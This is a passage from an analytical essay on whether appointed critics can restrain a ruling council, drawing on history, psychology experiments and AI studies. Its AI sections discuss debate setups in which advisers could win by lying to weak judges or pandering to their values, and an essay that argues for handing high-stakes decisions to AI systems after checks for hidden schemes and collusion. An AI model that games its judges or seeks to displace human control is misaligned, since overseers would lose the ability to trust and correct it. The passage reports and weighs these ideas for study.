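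If the judge catches a false step 80% of the time, the honest adviser wins eight rounds in ten and gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per round, while the dishonest one loses 0.6. Over thousands of training rounds, that difference should push both systems towards honesty. If the judge caught only half of the false steps, both advisers would average zero, and if the judge caught fewer than half, the dishonest adviser would score higher.

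Next suppose the advisers agree on the history but disagree about whether protection from demagogues matters more than the freedom of later generations to govern themselves. The judge is a council member who sides with protection nine times in ten, whatever anyone says. The adviser who defends protection earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per round, more than an honest adviser earned in the historical dispute. If both advisers are free to choose their positions, they will learn to argue from the judge's values and stop opposing each other. An adviser that must argue for freedom will lose nine times in ten even if it is right.

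Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for poor judging. If all five council members judged independently with the same odds, a majority would catch the false historical step about 94% of the time, but it would also side with protection about 99% of the time. Adding judges from the same group reduces random mistakes but makes a shared preference even more decisive. Judges from outside the council with different values would help more. Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the judges' verdicts. This would save the council time, but an accurate model would copy its preference for protection.

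The paper acknowledges this weakness. It discusses belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and asks whether debate could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Its suggested remedies include choosing better judges, training them, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably. It also proposes an experiment to test whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people are prone to it. Someone could run that experiment on the council before trusting its verdict.

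The two disputes are less separate in practice than in the example. A member may favour protection partly because of false beliefs about history, or may never have noticed that her principle would also justify giving her rivals a veto. Debate can reasonably be expected to correct a factual error, a hidden step in an argument, or an inconsistency that the judge would want to fix, but not a value that the judge understands and is content with. Because each debate follows a single line of argument, it may also do badly when a conclusion rests on many small considerations, as the case against a permanent veto may well do.

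### Handing the decision to the AI

If a judge won't listen to critics, one option is to find better critics and another is to replace the judge. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) supports the second option, arguing that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality and change their values as they learn. The essay argues that such systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. Its pseudonymous author, a blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, and it was published in June 2026.

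Bentham's Bulldog accepts that keeping people in charge with AI advice would be better than having no advice, but argues that people would ignore the advice they most needed. People correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, which leaves the ones they resist. For example, if an AI system urged drastic action to help wild animals, most people probably wouldn't care. The essay compares a human veto over a superintelligent AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. This comparison assumes that the AI would make better moral decisions, which critics would dispute. A moral decision has no clear result, like a win in chess, that would prove the AI chose better.

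Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power to AI systems yet. The systems would first need to show that they have no hidden schemes, are good at philosophy, and have preferences that are stable but open to good reasons. They would also need a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. An early handoff should be reversible through some legal process.

Under this proposal, critics would do their most important work before the handoff, by trying to show that an AI system is unfit to decide. Afterwards, a human objection would matter only if the AI systems gave it weight, and most of the arguing would be among the systems. To guard against power grabs, the essay suggests that governments might require the leading models from different companies to agree on a plan, while human and AI investigators check for collusion. A single dissenting model could then block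 the plan, which is more power than any critic of the council has. But agreement among the models would be weaker evidence than it seemed if they had learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

These safeguards also depend on governments that can choose among several companies' models and send in investigators. No government has authority over the council, which could train a system on its own values, declare it morally reflective, and give it the permanent veto. That would be worse than leaving the veto with humans, because five people might still change their minds.

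## The case that appointed dissent protects those in power

Sceptics doubt that appointed critics would change the minds of the council's five members. Some go further and argue that a hearing can make a bad decision easier to carry out, because everyone who took part believes the objections got a fair chance. If they are right, people living under a permanent veto could be worse off if the council has an official critic than if it has none.

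### The domestication of dissenters

The claim owes much to Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. His *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) tried to explain how the able and well-meaning officials he had watched there led the United States into a war he considered brutal and probably unwinnable. The government had few real experts on Vietnam, he wrote, and shut them out as the issue became more sensitive. Doubters appeared anyway, but they made little difference.

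Thomson called this treatment of doubters the "domestication of dissenters". A dissenter wanted to stay in the group, and his colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so they made him feel at home. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good afterwards because he had fought for what was right. The others felt good because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing, and they went on to escalate the war.

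Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson, later filled the same role. Johnson reportedly greeted him at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone who heard the nickname knew what Moyers was about to say, which must have made him easier to ignore. Thomson admitted that he had been affected too. His boss at the White House used to call him his "favorite dove", which gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

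He also described an "effectiveness" trap. Officials valued their reputation for getting things done, which they could lose by objecting too often. So they gave way on the current issue to keep their influence for later ones, and rarely resigned in protest for the same reason. This reasoning can be sound in each case, since a single protest will probably fail and reduce the official's influence, but an official who applies it to every decision never protests.

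The administration also used its doubters to calm other doubters. One of Thomson's White House colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954 and had misgivings about the policy, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. He drafted replies to important critics, wrote conciliatory lines for the president's speeches, and met delegations of Quakers, clergymen, academics and housewives. He was ordered to keep them away from the busy policymakers, most of whom had no doubts. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and lost a fight to put a question mark after the title.

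In the same way, appointing a critic could make the veto clause more secure than if nobody had spoken against it. Suppose the council asks its most respected sceptic to argue against the veto. She accepts because the post gives her access to the council, and refusing it would lose her what influence she has. The five members listen for an afternoon, ask good questions and keep the clause. Two of them had felt uneasy, but now feel better because someone has voiced their worry for them. The sceptic doesn't resign, because she has had her say. Some outsiders stop objecting when they hear that the veto survived a searching critique.

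An AI critic has no career to protect, so it would escape the effectiveness trap. But it also couldn't resign and tell the newspapers why, as Ball and Moyers could have, so a ruler could disregard it without worrying about losing it.

### What Ball actually did

Ball's record fits Thomson's account only in part. In *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s*, the historian White found that Ball opposed the war much less consistently than his reputation suggests. In November 1961 Ball warned President Kennedy that the United States would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years. He then attended 25 meetings on Vietnam with Kennedy without speaking out like that again. In August 1964 he helped draft the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, in which Congress let Johnson use force as he saw fit. White attributes these silences to Ball's fear of becoming isolated, so the effectiveness trap was already affecting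 Ball before he became a devil's advocate.

Johnson gave Ball that job in September 1964, after Ball had argued against sending a naval patrol back into the Gulf of Tonkin. About two weeks later, Ball finished a 67-page memorandum attacking the assumptions behind the whole policy. He said more after the appointment than before it, though he raised no objection in February 1965 when Johnson decided to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam.

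Ball recalled that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, treated the memorandum "like a poisonous snake". Ball had not sent Johnson a copy because he didn't want to distract him during the election campaign. Johnson read it only in late February 1965, when Moyers passed it on, and by then he had already approved the bombing it argued against. He found it fascinating and asked why he hadn't seen it before.

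In July 1965 President Johnson's advisers met to consider sending 175,000 troops to Vietnam. Johnson asked for reservations and Ball gave his. When Ball said, "I have had my day in court," Johnson answered that he had not made up his mind, and he scheduled a second meeting for that afternoon so that Ball could propose an alternative. Ball predicted a long war, falling public support and eventual defeat, and recommended withdrawal. A week later Johnson announced that he was sending the troops.

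Ball's remark fits Thomson's picture of a domesticated critic, but Johnson's reply suggests that he wanted more than a clear conscience. Johnson may have been looking for a way out and found none he could accept, since he believed that losing South Vietnam would destroy American credibility. If so, he gave Ball's argument a real hearing and rejected it. But White thinks Johnson disliked Ball's attempts to win over other officials and felt that one devil's advocate in the administration was enough. If White is right, Johnson welcomed Ball's dissent on the condition that it persuaded nobody, which is close to what Thomson had in mind.

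Thomson himself conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Ball's case shows that a leader can appoint a sincere and well-informed critic, listen to him, and go ahead anyway. It is much harder to show that appointing Ball helped Johnson to escalate, because that depends on what Ball would have done without the appointment. His behaviour before September 1964 suggests that he would have stayed in his post and said less.

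### Selznick's theory of co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick had described a broader version of this process two decades earlier, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933, built dams, generated electricity and tried to develop a poor region of the American South. It promised to work through local people and institutions, and Selznick studied how that promise affected the agency. He defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence.

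Selznick used the term formal co-optation for cases where an organisation gives outsiders a visible role but no real power. The outsiders then share responsibility for decisions that someone else makes. He thought this described many of the farmers' associations that helped to run the TVA's fertiliser programme, because they mostly carried out other people's plans.

Informal co-optation is a quieter bargain with outsiders strong enough to cause trouble, and it does change the organisation's actions. The TVA needed the support of the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most say. In exchange, it let them shape its farm policy, and it ended up in conflict with another federal agency that was trying to help poor farmers.

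The usual complaint about tame critics fits only formal co-optation. The colleges got something for joining because they had power of their own, which most of the farmers' associations lacked. The council's critics would be in the same position as the associations unless someone outside the council gave them a source of power.

Selznick's theory also gives a reason to expect less co-optation under a ruling group. Organisations co-opt people who threaten them, and nobody can threaten a group that no longer needs soldiers, officials or workers. The council might still want a critic to ease its members' consciences or to win public approval. But it wouldn't need to co-opt anybody, and it could be blunter with a critic who annoyed it.

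### The Church's Promoter of the Faith

Ball's role was informal, and Johnson could end it whenever he liked. A council might hope to do better by writing the critic's job into its rules, as other institutions have done. The best-known example is the original devil's advocate, the Catholic official whom Mill mentioned with approval.

Pope Sixtus V established the office, formally called the Promoter of the Faith, in 1587, although records mention an officer of this kind earlier in the century. The Promoter, a church lawyer, argued against making a candidate a saint. He looked for flaws in the candidate's character and gaps in the evidence, and he questioned the reported miracles. The office had force because another lawyer, who argued for the candidate, had to answer the Promoter's written objections before the case could move forward.

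The Promoter lost his role as opposing counsel in 1983, when Pope John Paul II replaced a process resembling a trial with one more like a historical inquiry. The office still exists, though people often say John Paul II abolished it. The Promoter now has the additional title of Prelate Theologian and still takes part in the study of each case. During the investigation, a different official, the Promoter of Justice, now examines whether the inquiry is accurate. The Church can still seek hostile witnesses if it chooses. Before the beatification of Mother Teresa in 2003, it interviewed Christopher Hitchens, an atheist writer who had published a book attacking her.

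Critics of the reform often make an unfair comparison between the 482 people John Paul II canonized and a total of 98 for all his twentieth-century predecessors. The lower figure seems to count each group of martyrs as one case. Paul VI canonized 22 Ugandan martyrs in 1964 and 40 English and Welsh martyrs in 1970, and most lists give him more than 80 saints. Of John Paul's 482, about 340 belonged to three groups of martyrs who died in Korea, Vietnam and China. Earlier popes had beatified most of them, the step before canonization, under the old rules.

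Even a fair count would prove little, because the reform changed several things at once. It moved much of the investigation to local bishops, and the Church came to require fewer miracles. John Paul also wanted more saints from more parts of the world. Any of these could have raised the total even if the critic's role had not been weakened. A higher total also wouldn't show that the Church made more mistakes, because there is no independent way to find out who is a saint.

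Defenders of the reform can say that historians with access to archives examine a life better than two lawyers arguing about it, so it isn't obvious that the Church lost anything when the Promoter's role shrank. But the pope, who has no superior in the Church, needed only to issue a document to take away the main function of an adversarial office that had lasted almost four centuries.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

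Israel's military intelligence directorate failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Its analysts had believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, so they assumed the Egyptian troops massing at the Suez Canal were there for an exercise. After the war, the directorate set up a small review unit to act as a devil's advocate. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly that the opposite is more likely.

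Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers wrote papers against the prevailing assessment, which went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. The officers also examined dangerous developments that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely. The unit therefore had access and standing but could only advise.

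On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had again settled on a reassuring belief, this time that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm. Israeli media later reported that the devil's advocate unit had circulated warnings against this view in September. These warnings are hard to judge from press reports alone, because their value depends heavily on how specific they were and who read them. A general warning of trouble would have given commanders little to act on. Officers whose job is to argue the opposite will also produce many warnings that come to nothing, which gives their readers some excuse for discounting the next one.

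Authentic dissent did no better, so the failure can't be blamed simply on the fact that these critics were doing a job. The New York Times reported in late 2023 that an analyst in Israel's signals-intelligence unit had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched the group's plan for a large invasion. She believed the danger was real, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

There is also little sign that anyone co-opted the unit. The reports can be read as showing that people in charge received a warning and didn't believe it. A sceptic could argue instead that commanders relaxed because they knew someone was already checking for groupthink. That is possible, but it is conjecture, and the first reading is simpler.

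### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The Dissent Channel, through which American diplomats can send a confidential objection to the secretary of state, grew out of the war that Thomson wrote about. In 1970 more than fifty Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire them all, but the official put him off. Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, write in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that the department gave officers a formal right to dissent in February 1971 and officially created the channel in April 1972.

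The founders of the State Department's Dissent Channel had mixed purposes. Reformers wanted younger officers to have a say in policy. But *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, published by the diplomats' professional association, AFSA, states that the channel was also meant to keep dissent out of the press. Instructions from November 1971 told officers to keep their objections in-house, at least at first. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, complained at the time that nobody would have to act on the objections.

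The State Department's Policy Planning Staff has to answer each dissent message. A version of the department's rules (State Department, 1998) forbids reprisals and makes them grounds for disciplinary action. But dissenters can't delay a decision and have no right to a hearing.

The results have been modest. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) describes more than twenty of the 123 messages sent by then, drawing on six months of interviews with diplomats. One officer asked for signs warning American travellers about dangers on the Pan American Highway in Panama, and the department put them up. Another, in Geneva, objected to a rule requiring American delegations to vote against all new spending by United Nations bodies. He won a compromise that let the ambassador to the UN make exceptions.

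A third message nearly changed how the United States voted at the UN. Junior officers at the US mission objected to voting to let a delegation from the Khmer Rouge, who had killed a large part of Cambodia's population, keep the country's seat. They convinced Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, but he reversed his decision after officials in the department's Asian bureau put pressure on him.

Some dissenters suffered for using the channel. Thomas Boyatt protested in 1974 against Henry Kissinger's policy on Cyprus and lost his post within days. Five months later he got a reply that only acknowledged receipt of his message. He became an ambassador after Kissinger left. Arthur Purcell, a labour specialist in Australia, used the channel in 1977 when his embassy refused to forward his reports. He received the worst performance rating of his career and took early retirement. A grievance board later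 found that his superiors had penalized him for using the channel. It removed the ratings from his file but couldn't reprimand the two ambassadors involved because, as political appointees, they had no personnel files in which to record a reprimand.

Hannah Gurman, who studied the channel's early years, has made the fullest case against it. According to Offenbach's review of her study, she concluded that the channel did more to "isolate, discipline, and contain dissent" than to advance the dissenters' views. Officers who could register a complaint internally were less likely to make it public. Gurman went further in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), arguing that the channel's failure to affect policy was a sign that it had succeeded in quelling dissent in a way the public could support.

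Offenbach found Gurman's argument convincing on the whole, but he noted that she hadn't shown what part Nixon himself played in creating the channel. Her claim about containment also assumes that officers would otherwise have leaked or resigned, and some would have. A former diplomat explained in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) that he had resigned ten years earlier instead of using the channel because he thought resignation would have more impact. His decision supports Gurman's view that the channel muffles dissent, but it also shows that a determined dissenter could bypass it by resigning.

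Berndt and Holzer defend the channel, writing that its messages have prompted reviews, shifted timetables, and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Much of the recent evidence is still classified, so outsiders can't check this. They also point out that most dissent in the department happens in ordinary memos and meetings, where nobody counts it.

That makes the low numbers hard to interpret. The department's archives hold 404 messages, and diplomats sent almost nine a year on average between 1972 and 2017. A senior official told Bird that falling use might mean that other ways of disagreeing were working, while the outgoing chair of the Open Forum blamed fear. Diplomats sent 75 messages in the four years of the Carter administration, which encouraged them to use the channel, and only 84 in the following twelve years, which gives the second explanation some support.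 Although a rule protected dissent, use of the channel seems to have depended heavily on whether leaders wanted to hear it.

The channel still existed in September 2026. The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), which it revised that month, exempts messages sent through the "internal dissent channel" from the checks that apply to public statements. But new diplomats may never hear of the channel. AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets* (2025) relays a New York Times report that training for new staff no longer mentions it. Diplomats also have less room to speak elsewhere. According to The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026), the department has extended its review of what employees say in public and loosened its own guidelines for disciplining them, without formally consulting their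 association. These changes may make diplomats who know about the channel hesitate to use it.

### China's imperial censors

A secretary of state answers to a president, who has to face voters and courts. The closest historical example of critics serving an unchecked ruler is imperial China, where for about two thousand years emperors employed officials whose duties included telling them they were wrong.

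Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), remonstrance officials criticized the emperor's decisions while a separate body, the Censorate, watched over the bureaucracy. By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) the censors did both. Charles Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966) is the standard study in English. The Ming had posts for about 110 investigating censors, who held low rank but could write directly to the throne. They could accuse any official, however senior, and object to the emperor's own conduct. The emperor didn't have to agree, and he could demote, flog, exile or execute them.

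The censors mostly watched other officials on the emperor's behalf. This helps explain why the system lasted so long, since even an emperor who hated criticism had a use for people who would report corruption in the provinces. The system's long life is therefore weak evidence that emperors valued being contradicted. Officials used it too, and in the late Ming rival factions traded accusations through friendly censors.

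Some censors were punished severely for their criticism. In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior censor, accused the eunuch Wei Zhongxian of 24 crimes. Wei dominated the court of a young and inattentive emperor, and the next year Yang died in prison after torture. Emperors also had gentler ways to limit criticism. The Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, grew tired of his officials' complaints and for years refused to fill vacant posts, including many of the censors'. Officials in another set of offices had been able to send back edicts they thought mistaken. In 1723, under the next dynasty, the Yongzheng emperor merged those offices into the Censorate, and the officials kept their titles but lost much of their independence.

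### Five routes to failure

The critics in these cases failed in different ways, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to design something better.

| Route | What happens | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | The critic keeps speaking, and the hearings make the policy easier to accept | Ball and Moyers, as Thomson saw them |
| Ignored | The critic gives a warning and nobody responds to it | Israel's devil's advocate unit in 2023, if the press reports are accurate |
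| Starved of staff | The office exists but its posts stay empty | Censors under the Wanli emperor |
| Stripped of powers | The office survives but loses its means of forcing an answer or a delay | The Promoter of the Faith after 1983 |
| Punished | The critic suffers for speaking, and others learn from it | Yang Lian; Purcell, much less severely |

A ruler gains something from co-opting a critic. Hearing the critic out reassures colleagues and calms opponents, so the policy meets less resistance. Sceptics tend to describe all of these cases as co-option because the people in power got their way each time, but a ruler gains nothing comparable from ignoring a critic. The unread warning may even harm him later, when an inquiry finds it in the files and asks why he did nothing. Punishing a critic is further still from co-option. Wei Zhongxian had Yang Lian killed because the accusations were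 dangerous to him, which they would not have been if the censors' role had been merely ceremonial.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the decision would have been harder to carry out without the critic. For Ball, the answer is uncertain. For the Israeli unit, it is probably no, because Israeli commanders would have held the same view of Hamas anyway. For the Dissent Channel, it may be yes, at least in the 1970s, when leaks seriously threatened the administration and officials wanted a way to prevent them.

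An institution can also fail in more than one way. If Gurman is right, the Dissent Channel soothed some diplomats. It also ended Purcell's career. An officer in Poland used it to predict that the government was about to impose martial law, but he never got an answer because the government did so before anyone had replied.

### Successes are harder to see

Defenders of appointed dissent can accept all of these stories and still object to how sceptics chose them. Historians study Vietnam and the attack of October 2023 because they were disasters. If a critic talks a ruler out of a bad plan, there is no disaster to investigate and usually no book about it. Similarly, few people ever heard of the weak candidates for sainthood whom the Promoter of the Faith stopped. People are also more likely to remember critics who turned out to be right than devil's advocates whose objections were wrong and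 sensibly overruled.

Histories of catastrophes could greatly understate how often appointed critics succeed. Suppose critics speak at 200 hearings and change the decision at 40 of them. Of the other 160 decisions, ten end in catastrophe, and historians write only about those ten. Someone who reads all the books will see critics fail every time, though they changed one decision in five.

Some appointed critics have changed a ruler's decision. In 626 Emperor Taizong of the Tang dynasty approved a plan to conscript strong youths who were under eighteen. According to the traditional histories, the order needed the signature of Wei Zheng, a remonstrance official, who refused several times. Taizong angrily summoned him and demanded an explanation. Wei Zheng replied that the plan would use up the next generation of soldiers and farmers and break promises Taizong had made to his people. Taizong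 withdrew the order and rewarded him.

Accounts of Taizong may be too favorable, because court historians presented him as a model ruler and he cared a good deal about how they would describe him. But they also recorded that after Wei Zheng died in 643, Taizong turned against his memory and had his memorial stone pulled down. In 645 Taizong led a costly and unsuccessful invasion of Goguryeo, a kingdom in Korea and Manchuria, and reportedly said afterwards that Wei Zheng would have stopped him.

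Appointed critics had a better-documented success under the Wanli emperor, the same one who left the censors' posts empty. He badly wanted to pass over his eldest son and make a younger one his heir. Officials, with censors prominent among them, protested for some fifteen years, and he dismissed or demoted many of the protesters. In 1601 he gave in and named his eldest son.

Both emperors depended on the people who opposed them. Taizong's order required a signature, if the histories are right, and the Wanli emperor could not run China without the officials who kept protesting. The council could change its own rules to remove the need for a signature, and AI systems could do the officials' work, so these successes are a weaker guide to what the council's critics could achieve. This difference doesn't strengthen the sceptics' favourite example either, because Johnson also depended on his officials,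 Congress and the voters, and he still overruled Ball.

A few cases are enough to refute the idea that an official critic guarantees better decisions. They can't show how often critics succeed, since nobody has a complete list of the hearings. They also only weakly support the claim that appointed dissent makes matters worse, because testing it would require comparing similar rulers with and without an official critic. Thomson's testimony makes that claim plausible for a government whose officials could otherwise have resigned and gone to the press. A group with nothing to fear from resignations or newspapers faces less opposition for a tame critic to defuse. The more likely danger there is that the council ignores its critics, removes their powers or punishes them, as popes and emperors could.

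## Whether assigned critics change how people think

Psychologists can give many small groups the same problem, put a critic in some of them, and compare the results, which is impossible with historical cases such as George Ball's dissent in the Vietnam meetings. They can also keep the critic's arguments the same and change only whether the critic seems to believe them.

### The same arguments, with and without conviction

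Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues published two experiments in 2001 that compared authentic dissent with a devil's advocate. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. The researchers had chosen a case that made people favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000 on a scale that ran past $525,000.

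Each participant read fake, prewritten arguments that seemed to come from the three other members, and learned on the first ballot that two of them agreed with her. In one version of the experiment, the third agreed as well. In another, the third argued for a high award because that was his real opinion. In the last, he made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

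Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted whether the thinking favoured the participant's own position or considered both sides. People who faced an authentic dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides evenly. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, and Nemeth writes that they seemed to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along".

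This weakens the case for appointing critics, but it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic. Nemeth reports a comparison with people who faced authentic dissent, not with the groups where everyone agreed. People can also list more reasons for a low award without voting for a lower one.

The second experiment, reported by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups of four spent eight rounds on a management problem, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the dissenter's comments from a script. In some groups she presented the comments as her own views. In the others the researchers asked her to play devil's advocate, and the other members either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she privately agreed with them, or knew that she believed what she was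 arguing. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could.

Only authentic dissent led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, not even the one whose listeners knew she believed her own argument. She held the same view as the authentic dissenter and used the same words, so the experimenter's request that she play devil's advocate seems to have been enough to remove the benefit.

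Ball was in much the same position when Johnson made him the official sceptic. If the council finds a sincere opponent of the veto and names her devil's advocate, its members may start to treat her objections as part of her job. It would be safer to invite her as an opponent and let her decide what to say. Nemeth didn't test a rule that obliges a group to hear its opponents. Such a rule might also weaken the opponents' effect, though probably less than assigning them a side would.

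Nemeth suggests that role-players fail because they show no courage, and because listeners can't change the mind of someone who is acting. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she similarly says that people can't argue with someone who is pretending. These are reasonable guesses that she made after seeing the results, and the experiments didn't test them.

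The "authentic" dissenters were also following a script, so the experiments show that people think more widely when they believe a dissenter is sincere. This differs slightly from Mill's view that people need to hear from someone who actually is sincere. A council can't easily get this effect from critics it appoints, because it knows it appointed them.

### Evidence in favour of devil's advocates

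Other researchers have found that assigned critics help. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to work on a business strategy problem. In devil's advocacy, some members attacked a plan the others proposed. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to offer a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The consensus groups talked until they agreed.

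Both kinds of organised criticism produced better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and more eager to keep working together. People may therefore prefer the method that gives them the worse plan, which is a reason not to judge a critic by how much the group enjoyed the discussion.

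Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk concluded from a 1990 meta-analysis that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

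Much of the apparent conflict with Nemeth arises because the experiments compared and measured different things. Schweiger and his co-authors compared organised criticism with ordinary discussion, so their results don't show whether a sincere dissenter would have done better still. They also scored each group's joint plan, while Nemeth's team looked at what individuals thought or wrote after the discussion. A critic could help a group fix flaws in its plan without making any member more open-minded.

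Schwenk found a benefit from devil's advocates, but Nemeth's second experiment showed none, possibly because critics in the strategy experiments attacked a specific plan that its authors then had to defend or repair, whereas Nemeth's participants could read the advocate's comments and move on. If so, this supports making the council answer each objection to the veto clause before voting.

### Groups that already disagree

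Scripts let researchers hold the arguments constant, but they don't show what happens when people really disagree and can speak freely. German psychologists have studied this by asking people for their opinions in private and then putting them in groups with others who agree or disagree with them.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey ran an experiment with 201 employees and managers on biased information seeking, the habit of looking for evidence that supports the option one already prefers. In some three-person groups everyone preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search. This seems to be partly because people who all agree feel more confident and so have less reason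 to look for evidence that they are wrong.

Dissenters can help a group decide well even when they are wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem with four candidates. Each member knew only some of the facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them, which is what makes a task a "hidden profile". Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when no member had started with the right answer. This gives some experimental support to Mill's point about Rousseau, that a mostly mistaken critic can still be useful.

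An assigned critic may work best when group members already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups make a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. Escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action, fell in groups that had both real differences of opinion and a devil's advocate. Perhaps a devil's advocate makes it easier for doubters to speak, but the result doesn't show why the combination worked.

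A devil's advocate is therefore of little use to a unanimous council. One could do more good if any of the five members privately doubts the veto, but she may not tell the others. The council could copy the researchers and have its members write down their views separately before anyone speaks. This would take little effort, and it would show whether the council already has authentic dissent before it looks for critics elsewhere.

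Real disagreement is harder for groups to tolerate than assigned disagreement. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis of team studies found that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. This is a correlation, and teams may well disagree more because their work is going badly. A larger meta-analysis by other researchers in 2012 found no strong link between such disagreement and poor performance. Still, the discomfort of real disagreement helps explain why groups so often prefer a devil's advocate to someone who actually disagrees.

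### An AI critic among seniors and juniors

Experiments with AI critics are recent and few. The most relevant ones for a ruling group come from Soohwan Lee and colleagues at UNIST, a university in South Korea, because they gave some participants power over others. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into twelve groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so that the junior usually disagreed with everyone else. Speaking up carried a small risk, because the seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus. (Everyone got the same pay in the end.)

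Each group did one task without AI and the other with an AI devil's advocate running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. After about every eight messages, the AI internally summarised the majority's opinion, expressed sympathy for it, and then gently questioned it. With the AI present, the juniors' average satisfaction rose from 3.92 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale for the process, and from 4.08 to 4.96 for the outcome. The seniors were also more satisfied. But the juniors didn't feel significantly safer about disagreeing, and they still felt much less safe than the seniors.

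The same team describes a more ambitious way to protect juniors in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A dissenter sends a private message to the AI, which rewrites it and posts it as its own opinion. The others can't punish the dissenter because they don't know who the dissenter is. The designers expected this to make people feel safer.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea with 96 people in 24 groups. Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In the AI task, half the groups had an AI that made only its own counterarguments, and the other half had one that also passed on the junior's private messages. In those groups, only the junior knew about the private channel.

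| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree (out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (out of 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel made the juniors feel less safe and more marginalised. Interviews suggest this was because the seniors ignored what the AI said, even when it was passing on a junior's opinion. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring the AI's own arguments hurt nobody's feelings, but juniors who had sent private messages had to watch their opinions be ignored without being able to defend them. Some juniors also complained that the AI made them sound too formal, or that they had to wait several turns for it to speak.

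Lee and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that the private channel increased juniors' participation. The juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more, but the increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

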